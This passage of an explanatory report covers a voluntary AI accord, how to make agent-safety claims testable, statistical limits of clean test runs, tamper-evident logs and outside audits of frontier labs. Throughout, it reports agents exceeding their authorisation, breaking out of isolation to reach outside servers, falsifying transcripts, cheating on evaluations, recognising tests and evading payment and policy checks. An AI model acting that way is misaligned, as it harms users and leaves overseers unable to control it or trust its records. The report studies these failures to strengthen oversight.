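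If the team does record the event properly, the next person who could find it is the auditor, but **the commitment doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor**. An accounting firm might confirm that the lab has an incident procedure without ever reading the agent's log. A security firm might reproduce the break-in but not ask who decided against reporting it. The commitment is only to hire an "external auditor". It doesn't specify what skills the auditor needs or what the lab must let the auditor see, and it leaves out the independence rules that other industries have.

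**The auditors also have no deadline for finishing**, as Stan points out. The lab could keep its promise by hiring a firm in December 2026 and still have no report in December 2027. By then the agent, its model and its permissions would all have changed, so any report would describe a system the lab no longer ran.

None of the five commitments requires the board committee to do anything after its review, even if the audit result is bad. If the auditor concluded as early as June that the lab had left working passwords where its agents could read them, the committee might receive that report, or only a page about it in management's own update. The directors could then order the lab to search every log for passwords and delay a new agent until it had done so, or they could take no action.

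The supplier might never find out about the intrusion. Its contract or a data protection law might require the lab to report it, but the December commitments do not. **The roadmap is the only item on the December list that a company has to announce**, and whether it must publish anything else is open. Customers who want to know whether the lab's agents stay within their permissions would learn only that the lab had hired an auditor.

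If the agent that entered the server belonged to a deployer, as the shop's refund agent does, the shop would have no monitoring team, auditor or board committee under the accord, even if the agent ran on a signatory's model. The lab that made the model might see unusual traffic, but the shop would probably hold the record of what the agent did.

### Arguments for and against the accord

Supporters can point to the accord's speed: if the companies meet their first deadline, each will have an auditor within 93 days of signing. Congress could hardly have acted as quickly. Duball describes Congress as being at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. In the EU, more than a year was due to pass between the publication of the code and the start of the Commission's enforcement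 powers. The accord would put auditors in place sooner than that, but it gives nobody enforcement powers comparable to the Commission's.

The accord also has the support of companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Huang said after the meeting that there was no conflict between innovation and safety, while Amodei spoke of "very real risks" and said that ways to address them were still being discussed. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Such agreement can help, because a lab that is alone in hiring an auditor bears a cost that its rivals avoid, and a common date removes part of that disadvantage. But a text that both Huang and Amodei can sign is likely to be vague on the points where they differ.

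Flexibility is another argument in its favour. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. If agents start to find passwords in log files, a lab can change its internal standard the same day, without waiting for a legislature. But it can just as easily weaken the standard before an audit. Labs have already rewritten their frontier safety frameworks, and an auditor who checks a company against its own rules will report full compliance if the company follows them, however weak they are. Publishing a dated copy of each version would let outsiders see whether the standard was getting stronger or weaker, but the companies have not promised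 to do that.

Some of the accord's clauses are vaguer than others. A lab could claim to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models if one employee briefly checked a dashboard once a week. The clause on hacking and access is more precise, and an auditor with good logs could usually tell whether an agent had entered the supplier's server, even if the rest of the accord stayed vague.

The lack of any penalty is a bigger problem than the wording. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI, but that doesn't address companies that break their own promises. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies for misleading their customers. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society,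 told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs, since the public suffers the consequences of the labs' unsafe decisions. "The only way" may be too strong, because companies also care about customers and reputation, but Pascal is right about the incentive. Common deadlines spread the cost of hiring an auditor across all six companies. But if one company delayed a product by three months because of a bad audit, for example, it alone would lose sales while its rivals carried on selling.

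Trump gave the clearest statement of trust in self-policing when he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen and said it is very hard for someone to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex. His view conflicts with the accord, which depends on outside auditors examining the models. It is also too pessimistic, since the government's own testers at CAISI already evaluate them. The models' complexity is a good reason to give auditors more time and better access rather than relying on the companies' word.

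It is unclear whether the accord is a first step towards law. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that it leaves later legislation possible, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. But Duball describes the accord as a stopgap and says that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The task force's 120 days run out less than two weeks after the last of the December deadlines, and no audit has to be finished by then, so officials may have to decide what the government should do about AI before they have seen any audit results.

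## Turning a promise about an agent into a claim that can be tested

Suppose the vendor of the shop's refund agent promises that "our agents stay within their permissions". An auditor can't check this yet, partly because "permissions" can mean either what the software lets the agent do or what the person in charge has authorised it to do. A promise about software limits alone adds little, since the software already enforces them. Customers mostly care about authorisation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent produces a list, but it also deletes a few promotional emails. Her mail software allowed this and she lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

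### The parts of a testable claim

Zhang and colleagues built a test of whether agents stay within their authorisation. Every task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of forbidden actions. In one task, the agent has to find out why a program won't compile. It may read a forum for help but may not post there from the user's account. An agent that posts on the forum and then reports the right fix has completed the task but exceeded its authorisation, so the test scores task completion and staying within authorisation separately. The software never blocks the forbidden actions, because the aim is to see what the agent does when it is able to overstep.

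The test has 286 tasks, developed from 44 real cases. The researchers ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. That rate doesn't predict how often agents overstep in everyday use, since the tasks put them under pressure to do so. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in the same harness. A claim about "our agents" that doesn't name the model could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

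A testable version of the vendor's promise needs at least seven parts:

| Part | In the vendor's claim | What the vendor could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3 of the agent, with a named model and fixed instructions | Test one version and sell another |
| Tools and permissions | Reads any order, sends email, pays up to $50 without approval | Test with the payment tool switched off |
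| Environment | Messages like those the shop received from January to March, plus attempts at fraud | Test only simple, polite requests |
| Forbidden outcome | A refund to the wrong person, or one that the shop's policy doesn't allow | Decide afterwards that a bad payment didn't count |
| Trial | One customer request, from first message to closed case | Count every tool call, so that the failure rate looks lower |
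| Tolerated rate | Fewer than 1 request in 1,000 | Call any result "low" |
| Confidence | 95% | Rest the claim on 20 trials |

Testers are often vague about what counts as one trial. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found seventeen different units in use. The choice of unit changes the failure rate. If an agent makes ten tool calls per request and sends one bad payment per 100 requests, it fails on 1% of requests but only 0.1% of calls.

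The tolerated failure rate is a business or policy decision. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $40, a rate of 0.1% costs it about $400 a month, which it might accept. It wouldn't accept the same rate for deleting the order database.

The tester also has to establish whether the forbidden outcome happened. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), which audited 12 public agent systems, found that developers often rely on the model's own report instead of checking its outputs. For refunds, the tester should check the payment system's records rather than rely on the agent's message that all went well.

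An agent that refused every refund would satisfy this claim. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that the test by Zhang and colleagues measures only overreach, and cites another study in which models often refused authorised actions that looked risky but weren't. A buyer would therefore want a second claim, such as that the agent completes at least 90% of valid refunds. Asking the user can help with both overreach and unnecessary refusals, though it takes time. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, since more cautious agents may ask more often.

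### Claims about behaviour and claims about practice

The vendor's claim describes how the agent behaves across many requests. Other claims describe practice, meaning what the company has set up and whether people follow it. Suppose the shop also uses an agent to pay suppliers, and promises that "every payment above $500 needs human approval". This claim allows no exceptions, so a single unapproved payment of $600 makes it false.

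| Claim | Subject | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 refund request in 1,000 ends in a forbidden payment | Behaviour | Many trials, then records from real use |
| Every payment above $500 needs human approval | Practice | The payment system's settings, an attempt to send $501 without approval, and a match between all large payments and their approvals |
| The vendor tests each new version before release | Practice | Dated test reports and release records |
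| The model has no hidden objectives | The model's inner workings | No current method settles it |

Checking a claim about practice usually takes less work and gives a clearer answer. For example, an auditor doesn't need thousands of trials to find out whether the payment system rejects an unapproved $501 payment.

But a practice can work exactly as described and still protect nobody. An agent could pay a $900 invoice in two parts of $450, or an employee could approve 300 payments an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The shop could improve the claim by applying the limit to each supplier's daily total and stating what the employee sees before approving. The word "needs" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a rule in the staff handbook. "The payment system does not release the money until an employee approves it" is harder to misread.

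### How many clean trials a claim needs

A tester who runs n trials and sees no failures has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form, ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

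| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures the bound allows at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The table treats each action as one trial. The true failure rate may be far below the bound or even zero, but the test gives a customer no reason to count on that. If each trial cost ten cents, a bound of 0.1% would cost $300 and a bound of one in a million would cost $300,000. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion trials.

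Short tests also often miss rare failures, and testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Kaur calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a 520-prompt test without a single failure 59% of the time. Testing works well for more common failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher at the usual 5% significance level takes 299 trials without a failure, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large.

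Kaur also shows how to calculate the number of trials to require from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and considers releasing the worse system 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should ask for at least 915 trials without a failure. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it should ask for at least 9,204.

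Each failure during testing sharply increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. A vendor that fixes the agent after a failure needs to rerun all the trials, not only the failed ones, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the agent.

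The earlier refund test had six bad payments in 1,000 requests, which puts an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate. But if all six came from the 200 requests with hidden instructions, the agent failed 3% of the time under attack, with an upper bound of nearly 6%. A report should therefore give the number of failures and trials for each kind of request. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both.

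Even a failure count with a stated total can leave unclear what counts as one trial. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged harmful for four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic reported the count by prompt. As Kaur notes, readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful, even though users receive responses one at a time.

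Some forbidden outcomes take several steps. To break into a supplier's server, a coding agent might have to find a password, enter the server and copy a file. Because complete successes are rare, testers often start the agent at each step in turn. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what a clean record from such tests implies about repeated attempts in real use. Let p be the small chance of passing each of k steps, and B the number of attempts at single steps:

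- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is about B × p^k.
- If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (B × p)^k / k!.

If a task has four steps, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk that an agent finishes it when the agent starts over each time, but multiplies that risk by about 16 when the agent keeps its progress. In the researchers' example, testers try each of four steps ten times without a success, which lets them claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. That claim holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only 10 if they don't. An agent that saves notes, or finds a password that keeps working, is closer to the case where progress is kept. The vendor's claim should therefore state what the agent can carry over from one attempt to the next.

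### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the vendor writes 120 scenarios and uses a program to make 25 variations of each, for 3,000 trials. An agent that spots one forged receipt will probably spot a reworded copy, so the variations add less information than their number suggests. Kaur gives the standard correction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

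Here m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence when the dependence is large. If no trial fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value.

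Human attackers create a similar problem. If an expert sends an agent 100 messages, adapting each one to the agent's previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial.

The rule also assumes the test resembles real use. If the shop's test has no messages in Spanish, 3,000 clean trials don't show how the agent treats customers who write in Spanish. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks.

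Agents may overstep more often in ordinary use than under attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious instructions. They also overstepped about as often when the action caused no direct harm as when it did. A vendor that tested only attacks, or counted only harmful results, would have missed many of these failures.

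A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The newest Claude model in the study was Opus 4.6, so current models may well do better.

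A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use because it is being graded, or worse because nobody will get hurt. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they raise the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

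Larger samples don't solve this problem, because even three million trials would give a precise measurement only of how the model behaves in tests if it recognises them as tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its result, so that a buyer can at least judge how far to trust a clean record.

Even a realistic test covers only the period when it is run. An attacker could wait to attack until the agent has passed, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) argues for continued observation after certification.

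### What records from real use can prove

Real use provides many more actions to check than tests do. A company whose agents take a million actions a day collects three million in three days, enough to put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate if none of them fails. But this works only if someone can recognise a failure in the records. A log may show that the agent sent $40 to the right card without showing whether the kettle was broken. Any failures the company finds this way will also have already affected customers.

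Records are especially good evidence for claims about practice, provided they contain the right fields. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that a log can show that an agent followed a rule such as "this tool needs the user's approval first", show that the agent broke it, or leave the question undecidable. If the shop's log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell for any payment whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds.

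An auditor also needs a record of the events around an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log leaves out the blocked attempt, the email looks routine, and an auditor has no reason to ask whether the agent was trying to evade the check.

Companies can also make records tamper-evident, usually with a hash, which is a short code computed from a record. Any change to the record changes the code. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

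1. Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
2. Nobody can delete or reorder entries.
3. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so a change to one breaks the links that follow.
4. The system also signs the entries, so that outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system.

A company that controls the whole log might still rebuild it from the beginning. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore proposes depositing the hashes with an outside service, such as a blockchain or a trusted timestamping service. The records, which may contain customers' data, stay with the company. If a record matches its hash a year later, an auditor knows the record existed in that form when the company deposited the hash.

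The auditor does not know whether the record is true, because a faulty or compromised system could write a false entry and lodge a valid hash of it. Agents may also falsify records, which is a reason to keep records out of their reach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in the Hugging Face breach had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

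| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which actions the system recorded, with what details | That the system recorded every action |
| Approval record | That someone approved a particular payment at a particular time | That the person read the request or understood it |
| Hashed and timestamped record | That nobody has changed it since a given time | That it was true or complete when the company stored it |

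Completeness is the hardest to show. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a design in which one component decides whether to allow an action, another carries it out and a third records it. Only the component that acts has the credentials to change anything, and it must get a receipt from the recorder before acting. An unrecorded payment would therefore require leaked credentials or a fault in one of these components. Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, acknowledge that the design depends on how well the operator manages its credentials, which cryptography can't guarantee. An auditor can also check payments more simply, by looking for any on the bank statement that are missing from the log.

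Avoiding delay is a weak reason for keeping poor records. The design by Rhodes and Kang added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a single machine, and the one that Nian and colleagues tested added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Neither figure comes from a large commercial system, but the delay could be many times longer in a refund agent without a customer noticing.

A perfect record can also show compliance with a bad rule. If the agent splits the $900 invoice into two payments of $450, a complete, signed log will show that it never broke the $500 rule. Brömme notes that a company can faithfully document a badly designed control. Rhodes and Kang make the same point about their own certificates, which show that an agent kept to its authorisation even if that authorisation was harmful.

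The company that runs the agent usually also keeps the log. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, argue that an outsider shouldn't have to accept a company's own records as proof of its claims. They suggest combining records from different organisations. In the shop's case, the shop would record what it authorised and the payment company would record what it paid.

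*Deviant Machines* (2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale, since a lab controls the record of an incident, the labels in it, and when it is released. OpenAI has said that reviewing petabytes of its agents' logs will take months, and outsiders can't treat those logs as evidence until someone has searched them. Meanwhile, the research group Transluce used public traces to date the agents' earliest known activity to March instead of May.

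### The argument that behavioural tests cannot be enough

The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is much harder to check than a claim about payments. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test can support it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Laws and guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control and has limited power to cause a catastrophe.
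2. Behavioural tests reveal only what a model does under test.
3. A model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
4. A clean record therefore can't show that the objective is absent, however long it is.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as those about bias or whether a model has a particular capability. They object to using it to show that something is absent.

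The third step doesn't require a model to recognise tests perfectly. The best model in the study by Li and colleagues scored 0.89 at recognising tests, well short of perfect, but a model with a hidden objective could behave well whenever it was unsure and act on the objective only when it was confident that the situation was real. More realistic tests would make this harder, but would not rule it out.

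The first step is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the primary legal text. One of the four, California's SB 53, explicitly requires developers to report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report would mean little unless the developer could rule out hidden objectives. That is a reasonable criticism of the law, but it doesn't mean the law demands such proof. They concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, since regulators in many fields ask for a sound process because proof of the outcome is unattainable.

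They propose that legal texts state what behavioural tests can and can't establish, and hold claims of absence to a different standard of evidence. They also want outside evaluators to examine the inside of models, which takes deeper access than most now get. They suggest three methods:

- **A linear probe** is a simple classifier that tries to read a property, such as deception, from the model's internal activity.
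- **Activation patching** replaces part of that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which helps to show what causes the behaviour.
- **A before-and-after comparison** checks whether the relevant mechanism appeared during safety training.

In their proposed pilot, an evaluator would try to reproduce all three results in a secure computing environment, with pass marks fixed in advance, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite some evidence that such methods work, an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones.

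For now, better behavioural tests combined with a structured safety argument seem insufficient for AI agents. Critics could argue that they should be enough because they are enough in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Nobody has a comparable account of how advanced models fail.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that probes might replace one kind of weak assurance with another. A probe can give the right answers without finding the mechanism that matters, and a company could train its model to satisfy the probe. They reply that the three methods have to agree. But agreement helps only if the methods fail for different reasons, and a model trained to pass all three might defeat them together. Seth and Sankarapu also think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible in secure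 environments for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

Another limitation, which the pilot's write-up doesn't discuss, is that the pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons". Outsiders can already test that claim by watching the model's behaviour. "The model has no hidden objectives" doesn't fit the required form, so the pilot would add evidence for claims that are already testable without helping to test the hardest ones.

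For agents, the most useful reply comes from research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do whether or not it has bad objectives. Seth and Sankarapu object that some laws require evidence about the model itself, which control can't provide. But a company can choose what to promise in a voluntary commitment. A lab can't currently prove that its coding agent has no objective that would lead it to break into a supplier's server, but it can promise that its network blocks every server outside a published list and that a system the agent can't reach records every attempt. An auditor can check both claims without knowing the model's objectives. The auditor would still have to test the block by attacking it, because OpenAI's agents got past their isolation controls before they reached Hugging Face.

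## How an outside audit of a frontier lab works

When a lab promises to block its coding agents from unapproved servers, most of the evidence about whether it does so is inside the company, in network settings, logs and the memories of people who approve exceptions. An outside auditor needs access to this evidence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest design for getting it. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

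Some of the paper's dozens of contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models. They would gain from a market for audits, but they also know first-hand how little access testers usually get.

The design does not cover companies that only deploy other companies' models, such as the vendor of the shop's refund agent. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

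### What the auditor examines

The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files; security failures, such as the theft of model weights; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, the auditor examines the lab's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The auditor checks hardware because records of chip use can reveal a training run or a group of agents that nobody mentioned. Governance includes who can approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff skip required steps.

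It would be cheaper to audit a single model. But Brundage and colleagues argue that such an audit can be right about the model and wrong about the company, in four ways:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the public product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the internal agents behind the Hugging Face breach.
- **Configuration drift.** The company changes the tools, filters or instructions after the audit, and the findings no longer describe the system in use.
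- **Unsafe combinations.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in pieces as part of an agent with many tools. The opposite also happens, when strong controls keep a risky model fairly safe.
- **Mismatched boundaries.** The company protects its public service well but stores its model weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

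This is a good case for auditing the whole company, but doing so makes the auditor's job much harder. The auditor has to combine findings about models, chips and management into one judgement, and no standard method for this exists yet. Brundage and colleagues call for research to develop one.

### The four assurance levels

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a lab's safeguards are terrible. Each level includes the access from the previous level and adds more. The costs are very rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

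| Level | Time and cost | Access | Main methods | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Test for dangerous capabilities, attack the system briefly, interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
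| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; incident records; release decisions; staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests, attack at length, confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Sophisticated fraud; hidden training runs; problems in areas nobody sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Monitor systems automatically, review major decisions as they happen | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring tools or hardware |
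| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; physical sites at short notice | Inspect without warning, check the hardware, use several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The levels differ most in how they handle a lab that lies. Suppose a lab runs a second group of coding agents without a network block and tells the auditor the group doesn't exist. At AAL-1 the auditor would probably believe the lab. At AAL-2 an employee might accidentally reveal something, but the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 the auditor would have a good chance of noticing chips in use that the lab hadn't accounted for. At AAL-4 the auditor should catch the lab even if it had also tampered with the monitoring.

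Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as models no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, perhaps those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both. AAL-4 is meant for very high-stakes uses, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

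AAL-1 seems too weak for most promises about agents, because it can't detect gaps between documents and practice, and promises about permissions or human approval concern practice. Brundage and colleagues concede that standards in some other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. A lab could still use one to meet the White House accord's December deadline for hiring an external auditor.

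### An audit of one claim, step by step

Suppose a lab claims, "Between January and March 2027, our network blocked every attempt by our internal coding agents to reach a server outside the approved list, and a log that the agents can't alter recorded each attempt." The agents ran two million sessions in those three months. The lab hires an auditor to check the claim at AAL-2.

The lab and the auditor first agree on which agents, sites and risks the audit covers. If it covers "internal coding agents", that should include agents in training and testing. The auditor writes down the planned tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them later. The contract should let the auditor choose the methods, and widen the scope after finding something unexpected.

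The auditor asks for the network settings, the approved list and its past versions, the logs, incident reports and records of computer use. The lab may reasonably worry about leaks, because these files would show a thief where the lab's defences are weak. An auditor who works for several labs could also carry secrets between them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the lab on monitored devices, and that only a few of them see the most sensitive files. Companies already use similar "clean teams" when they negotiate mergers. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that can hide the lab's model from the auditor and the auditor's test from the lab. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in production. An auditor doesn't need the model's weights to check a network block.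 Leaks are a bigger worry at AAL-3, where auditors get full access to every model. If the lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the lab.

The auditor picks 3,000 sessions at random and compares the lab's logs with separate records from the network equipment. If every session matches, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of sessions with a missing or false record. Out of two million sessions, 2,000 could still have missing or false records, so the auditor also checks the riskiest sessions, such as all those in which an agent found a password.

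**Interviews.** The network records don't cover machines outside that network, so the auditor asks engineers what they do when the block gets in their way. One engineer mentions 40 test machines that a research team set up in February without the block. Nobody was hiding them, but the people who wrote the claim didn't know about them. The auditor adds the machines to the audit.

To test the block on unapproved servers, the auditor gives the agents tasks that they can't finish without such a server, and security experts attack the block directly. The block holds on the main network, but on one of the 40 machines an agent reaches an outside server within an hour. The auditor also reads what the agents did instead of only counting passes, because agents may cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

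Tests can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. An auditor who tries to get agents to break out needs containment at least as good as the lab's own.

The lab sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors. The auditor records the lab's objections, but the lab can't rewrite the conclusion, which is that the claim was true of the main network but false of the 40 machines. The auditor recommends extending the block to those machines.

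**Follow-up.** Once the lab has done that, the auditor tests the machines again. The new finding is valid only while the conditions described in the report remain in place. If the lab gives its agents a tool that reaches the internet by another route, the finding should lapse until the auditor has checked the tool.

A lab that releases a model every two months can't wait four months for an audit of each one. Brundage and colleagues address the concern that audits are too slow for AI by proposing to check different parts of a company on different schedules. An auditor might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. The plan is sensible, but most of the continuous monitoring belongs to AAL-3, which isn't ready. For now, audits will probably work better for lasting controls,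 such as a network block, than for individual models.

### What stays confidential

Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the report for different readers. In the example, they might look like this:

| Reader | Version | What it would include |
|---|---|---|
| The board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators | Full report | The approved list, the location of the 40 machines and the agent's route out |
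| Other employees and relevant government bodies | Lightly redacted report | The failure and its cause, without details that would help an attacker |
| The public | Summary, which the auditor confirms is fair | The scope, the assurance level, the failure on some machines and the repair |

A short public summary may reassure people more than it should. Financial auditors have long struggled with this, because many people think an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors offer only reasonable assurance. Stating the scope and the AAL will help expert readers, but a customer who sees "independently audited" in a sales brochure is unlikely to look up what AAL-2 means. So the summary should also say in plain words what the audit could not have detected, such as a second group of agents that the lab had hidden.

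### What outside evaluators get today

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026 and found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The deepest arrangements they knew of, including pilots with METR and Apollo, gave evaluators at most access to models through an API (a connection for software), the models' reasoning, versions trained not to refuse requests, limited documents, one staff interview and private statements from the company. Some labs also limited the number of requests so tightly that testing became very slow, or switched to a weaker model without telling the testers.

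For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and didn't tie the assessment to any release.

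| | Earlier pilots with METR and Apollo | METR's 2026 pilot | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Models, reasoning, a few documents | Best internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information about use and monitoring | Models, sometimes with safeguards off; some companies' internal monitors |
| **Time** | Rarely more than a few weeks before launch | A one-month window, 16 February to 16 March | Tests before and after release |
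| **Right to publish** | Private contracts set the terms; METR had to submit some reports for approval | No company veto over the report, but companies could redact their own information | Publishes results itself, but the contracts behind such tests are rarely public |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the pilot as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may be true, but METR also disclosed weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could have left without the public finding out, provided it left before approving the use of its information. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them. Labs also give METR access and tokens (units of model use) for its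 research.

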